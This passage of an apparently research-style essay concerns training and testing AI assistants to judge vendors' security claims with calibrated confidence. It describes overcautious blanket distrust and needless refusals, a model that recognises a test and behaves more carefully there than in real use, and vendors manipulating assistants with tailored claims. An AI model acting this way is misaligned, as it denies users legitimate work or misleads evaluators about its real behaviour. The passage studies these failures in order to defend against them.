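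An easier option is to correct the model's stated confidence afterwards, without further training. If the claims it rates at 0.9 prove true 70% of the time, a program can replace 0.9 with 0.7. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that the stated confidence of untrained agents was useful for ranking but too high to use as a probability without such a correction. The correction can't improve the ranking, and it goes out of date when vendors change their behaviour.

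### Where true labels come from

All these methods except the consensus one need claims already known to be true or false. Reliable labels are scarce in security research in general. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey, found that only 16% of the papers it covered explicitly used labels verified by experts or against a reference.

Regulators' findings are the most realistic source, since they concern lies told by real companies. They are also slow. The FTC took twelve years to act on OkCupid. A worse problem is that some companies are never caught. Suppose 100 services make the same promise, 40 of them break it, and regulators catch 4. A developer who labels the other 96 as honest will train an assistant to assign a 0.96 probability that the promise is kept, when the correct figure is 0.60. The assistant would look perfectly calibrated on the developer's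 own data.

Breaches can expose false claims that regulators missed. If stolen files include letters that a service had promised to delete, the promise was false. But a service that hasn't been breached may also have kept every letter. A model may also remember the outcome of a famous case from its training data, and removing the company's name doesn't help much when the product is easy to recognize, such as a camera that hangs on a toilet. Real cases are best kept for a final check that uses only recent cases and only the evidence available before the facts became public.

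A developer who builds a simulated service knows exactly which of its claims are true. For example, they can build a small translation service that claims letters are "never stored", then add a line of code that copies every letter it translates to a second disk. But developers can only plant defects they think of, and invented companies can look fake. Using real material makes the invention less obvious. *BazaarBench* (2026), a simulated marketplace for AI agents, used 20,367 items from a public sample of eBay listings, though a language model wrote the buyers' and sellers' histories. A security test could similarly start from real privacy policies and audit reports and change the names and details.

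The developer of a simulation also decides what proportion of the services' claims are false, and the assistant may learn that proportion. Suppose half the claims are true in training, and the assistant correctly assigns a probability of 0.80 to a claim being true given certain evidence. That evidence has a likelihood ratio of 4. The same evidence should lead to a probability of 0.97 where 90% of claims are true, and 0.63 where 30% are. The developer should therefore vary the proportion during training and tell the assistant what it is.

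Matched pairs are the most promising way to teach the assistant which facts matter. In each pair, two services have the same website, prices and history but differ in one fact. For example, the measurement from one server matches the public build, and the measurement from the other doesn't. Ordinary examples differ in many ways, so it is hard to learn from them whether a service's measurement or its writing style indicates that its claims are false.

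In *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on small models that judge whether a response meets a given criterion, such as containing no hallucination. One model rewrote each example to reverse the correct verdict, and a second model checked the result by comparing the two versions in both orders. Training on these pairs as well as the original examples raised the average score over six criteria from 87.9 to 90.4 out of 100. The gain was modest but required no new real examples. None of the criteria concerned security claims.

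Pairs about evidence need more careful labels. If a server's measurement doesn't match, the claim that it runs the published program is false, but an expired audit report only removes a reason to believe that data is "never stored". Labelling every service with an expired report as a liar would teach the assistant to overreact. The simulation should instead generate a population of services. If half of them tell the truth, and 60% of the truthful ones and 30% of the others have a current report, the correct probability that a service is telling the truth is 0.67 with a current report and 0.36 with an expired one.

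### A test of the skill itself

No public benchmark seems to measure directly whether an assistant can judge a service's security claims. In *Loyal Agents*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe the closest one, LoyalAgent-Bench, which they built from 10,298 examples and plan to release. Some examples test whether an agent gives away its user's secrets, such as a tenant's maximum budget. Others add manipulative material, such as fabricated endorsements, to the evidence for a decision. The right decision is always the one supported by the evidence without that material, so the benchmark measures whether an agent relies on the sources its user authorised, not whether it can tell if an outsider's claim is true.

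Other benchmarks cover related skills. In *POLAR-Bench* (2026), a written policy already specifies which information the agent may share. *AgentTrap* (2026) covers malicious add-ons for agents, and *LLM4Trust* (2026) covers how well language models evaluate trust in general.

A direct test could use 400 simulated services in 200 matched pairs, with one true and one false claim in each pair. Half the pairs would have polished websites and half would have plain ones, so there would be 100 services for each combination of appearance and truth. One polished vendor might have an elegant security page, a genuine SOC 2 report and a valid signature on its attestation report, but run a program that appears in no public log. A plain vendor might have a page of unformatted text with two spelling mistakes, no audit, and a server whose measurement matches a build that anyone can reproduce. An assistant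 that judged by appearance alone would get half of the services right.

Each case would include a user's request, the value of the task, the cost of exposure, and one fixed sentence for the assistant to judge, such as "The operator can't read the letters." The assistant could then choose among several checks and stop at any point. The costs below are illustrative. They include the user's waiting time and use the same units as the translation worth 40.

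| Check | Cost | A planted problem it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Read the website and privacy policy | 0.1 | The policy lets staff open documents |
| Verify the attestation report and look up the measurement | 0.1 | The server runs an unpublished program |
| Look up the auditor's licence | 0.3 | The audit firm doesn't exist |
| Read the full audit report | 0.5 | The audit covers a different product |
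| Inspect the source code | 2 | An error log copies every letter |
| Write to the vendor | 4 | The vendor admits that it holds the keys |

For some simulated services, no amount of checking should produce decisive evidence, because real services often have none. The assistant would then have to give a middling probability, and calibration matters most in that range.

The Brier score would grade the assistant's confidence. Each of the assistant's decisions would be scored by the value of the task, minus any harm and the resources used for its checks. A refusal would count as needless if the assistant sent nothing when the available evidence justified sending at least a redacted copy. Refusing an honest service that offered no evidence wouldn't count, since the assistant couldn't have known the service was honest.

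The test should use the simulated servers' logs to find out what the assistant sent. *DUMA-Bench* (2026), a security benchmark for agents, does this for refunds. Its checking program fails an agent if the log contains a refund without verification, whatever the agent told the customer.

Four simple strategies show what the scores would mean. The figures use the values for the medical letters, leave out the cost of checks, and assume decisive evidence was available for every service.

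| Strategy | Brier score | Average value per service | Needless refusals among truthful services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say 0 and send nothing | 0.50 | 0 | 100% |
| Say 0.5 and always send redacted letters | 0.25 | +5 | 0% |
| Say 0.9 to polished vendors and 0.1 to plain ones | 0.41 | +2.5 | 50% |
| Know the truth | 0 | +20 | 0% |

An assistant that trusted services because of their good design would score lower than one that stayed noncommittal about every service. To be worth using, an assistant would have to score above +5 after deductions for its checks.

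A single combined score would hide the trade-off between caution and usefulness. *PRIME* (2026), which makes agents support their actions with evidence, reports the two separately. An extra verification step reduced wrongly authorised actions from 4.6% to 0.8% of tasks, while the score for useful work fell from 57.5 to 55.1. The extra step seems worthwhile for medical letters, but perhaps not for a weather forecast.

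### What could go wrong

A model may learn to rely on surface cues. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models a discussion in which one source supported its figure with impossible statistics, such as a margin of error far too small for a survey of 2,400 people. The impossible statistics increased the source's influence about 74% as much as valid ones did. Yet when the models reviewed the same margin of error by itself, they identified the flaw at least 95% of the time.

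Names have a similar effect. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) found that a news outlet's name influenced models' credibility ratings 1.79 times as much as the evidence in the article.

Training on matched pairs should help, because both members of a pair look equally impressive. Zangooei and colleagues have tested such training, but only on other kinds of judgement. The assistant could also examine each document in a separate session and pass on only the result. Pradhan and Goley's review of isolated claims supports the separate examination, though most of their models still missed an impossible p-value, a standard measure of statistical significance. Ordinary software should do the arithmetic where it can. Nobody seems to have tested whether a model then weighs the separate results properly.

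Vendors will tailor their security and privacy claims to persuade AI assistants. Tang and colleagues showed that AI sellers already exaggerate to win AI buyers, and *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) describes an experiment in which a seller's model sees a screenshot of the shop and its rivals' market shares before rewriting a listing. Because vendors adapt, a fixed set of false claims soon becomes poor training material. The remedy is to train the assistant against a simulated vendor that can see the assistant's verdicts and rewrite its own pages, then test the assistant on vendors that weren't used in training.

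Huang and colleagues have tested part of this by training small models on manipulated evidence. One model's share of correct decisions rose from 51.6% to 80.5%, but the manipulated evidence was fixed in advance. Only the training against leaks used a live opponent, and that opponent didn't learn. Louck and colleagues tested a defence against false claims about competitors, but it doesn't cover a vendor's claims about itself. A vendor that keeps improving its own privacy page is therefore still an untested threat.

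A model may also recognise a test, for example by noticing that a company has no history outside the simulation. It may then check everything carefully in the test but still believe sales pages in real use, which would make its calibration score useless to users. The developer can make the simulation harder to spot by running real software on rented servers, giving companies plausible histories, and mixing test cases into ordinary errands. The developer can also compare how often the assistant runs each check in the test and in real use with similar services, and treat a large difference as a warning. These remedies are reasonable, but no published study appears to have tried them on security claims.

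Finally, training can produce blanket distrust. Pradhan and Goley gave their models a checklist of the exact statistical errors to look for. The checklist reduced Claude Opus 4.5's reliance on impossible statistics by 0.39, on a scale where 1 means adopting the source's figure completely, but it also reduced reliance on valid ones by 0.18. They call this blanket scepticism, which is slightly too strong because Opus did become more discerning. Still, an assistant that reacted this way would reject honest services.

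The remedy is to include plenty of truthful services in training and penalize refusal. The Brier score already penalizes blanket distrust when an assistant states its confidence. If 60% of claims are true, an assistant that says 0.1 about all of them scores 0.49, about twice as bad as one that always says 0.6. For decisions, the reward has to include the value of the completed task. Huang and colleagues used such a reward to reduce leaks, adding points for progress on the user's task and subtracting half the leakage score. One model's leakage fell from 57.7% to 19.0%, while its usefulness rose from 52.5% to 59.5%. A comparison model trained on writing stories also improved its combined score, but its usefulness fell, apparently because it leaked less only by giving less informative answers.
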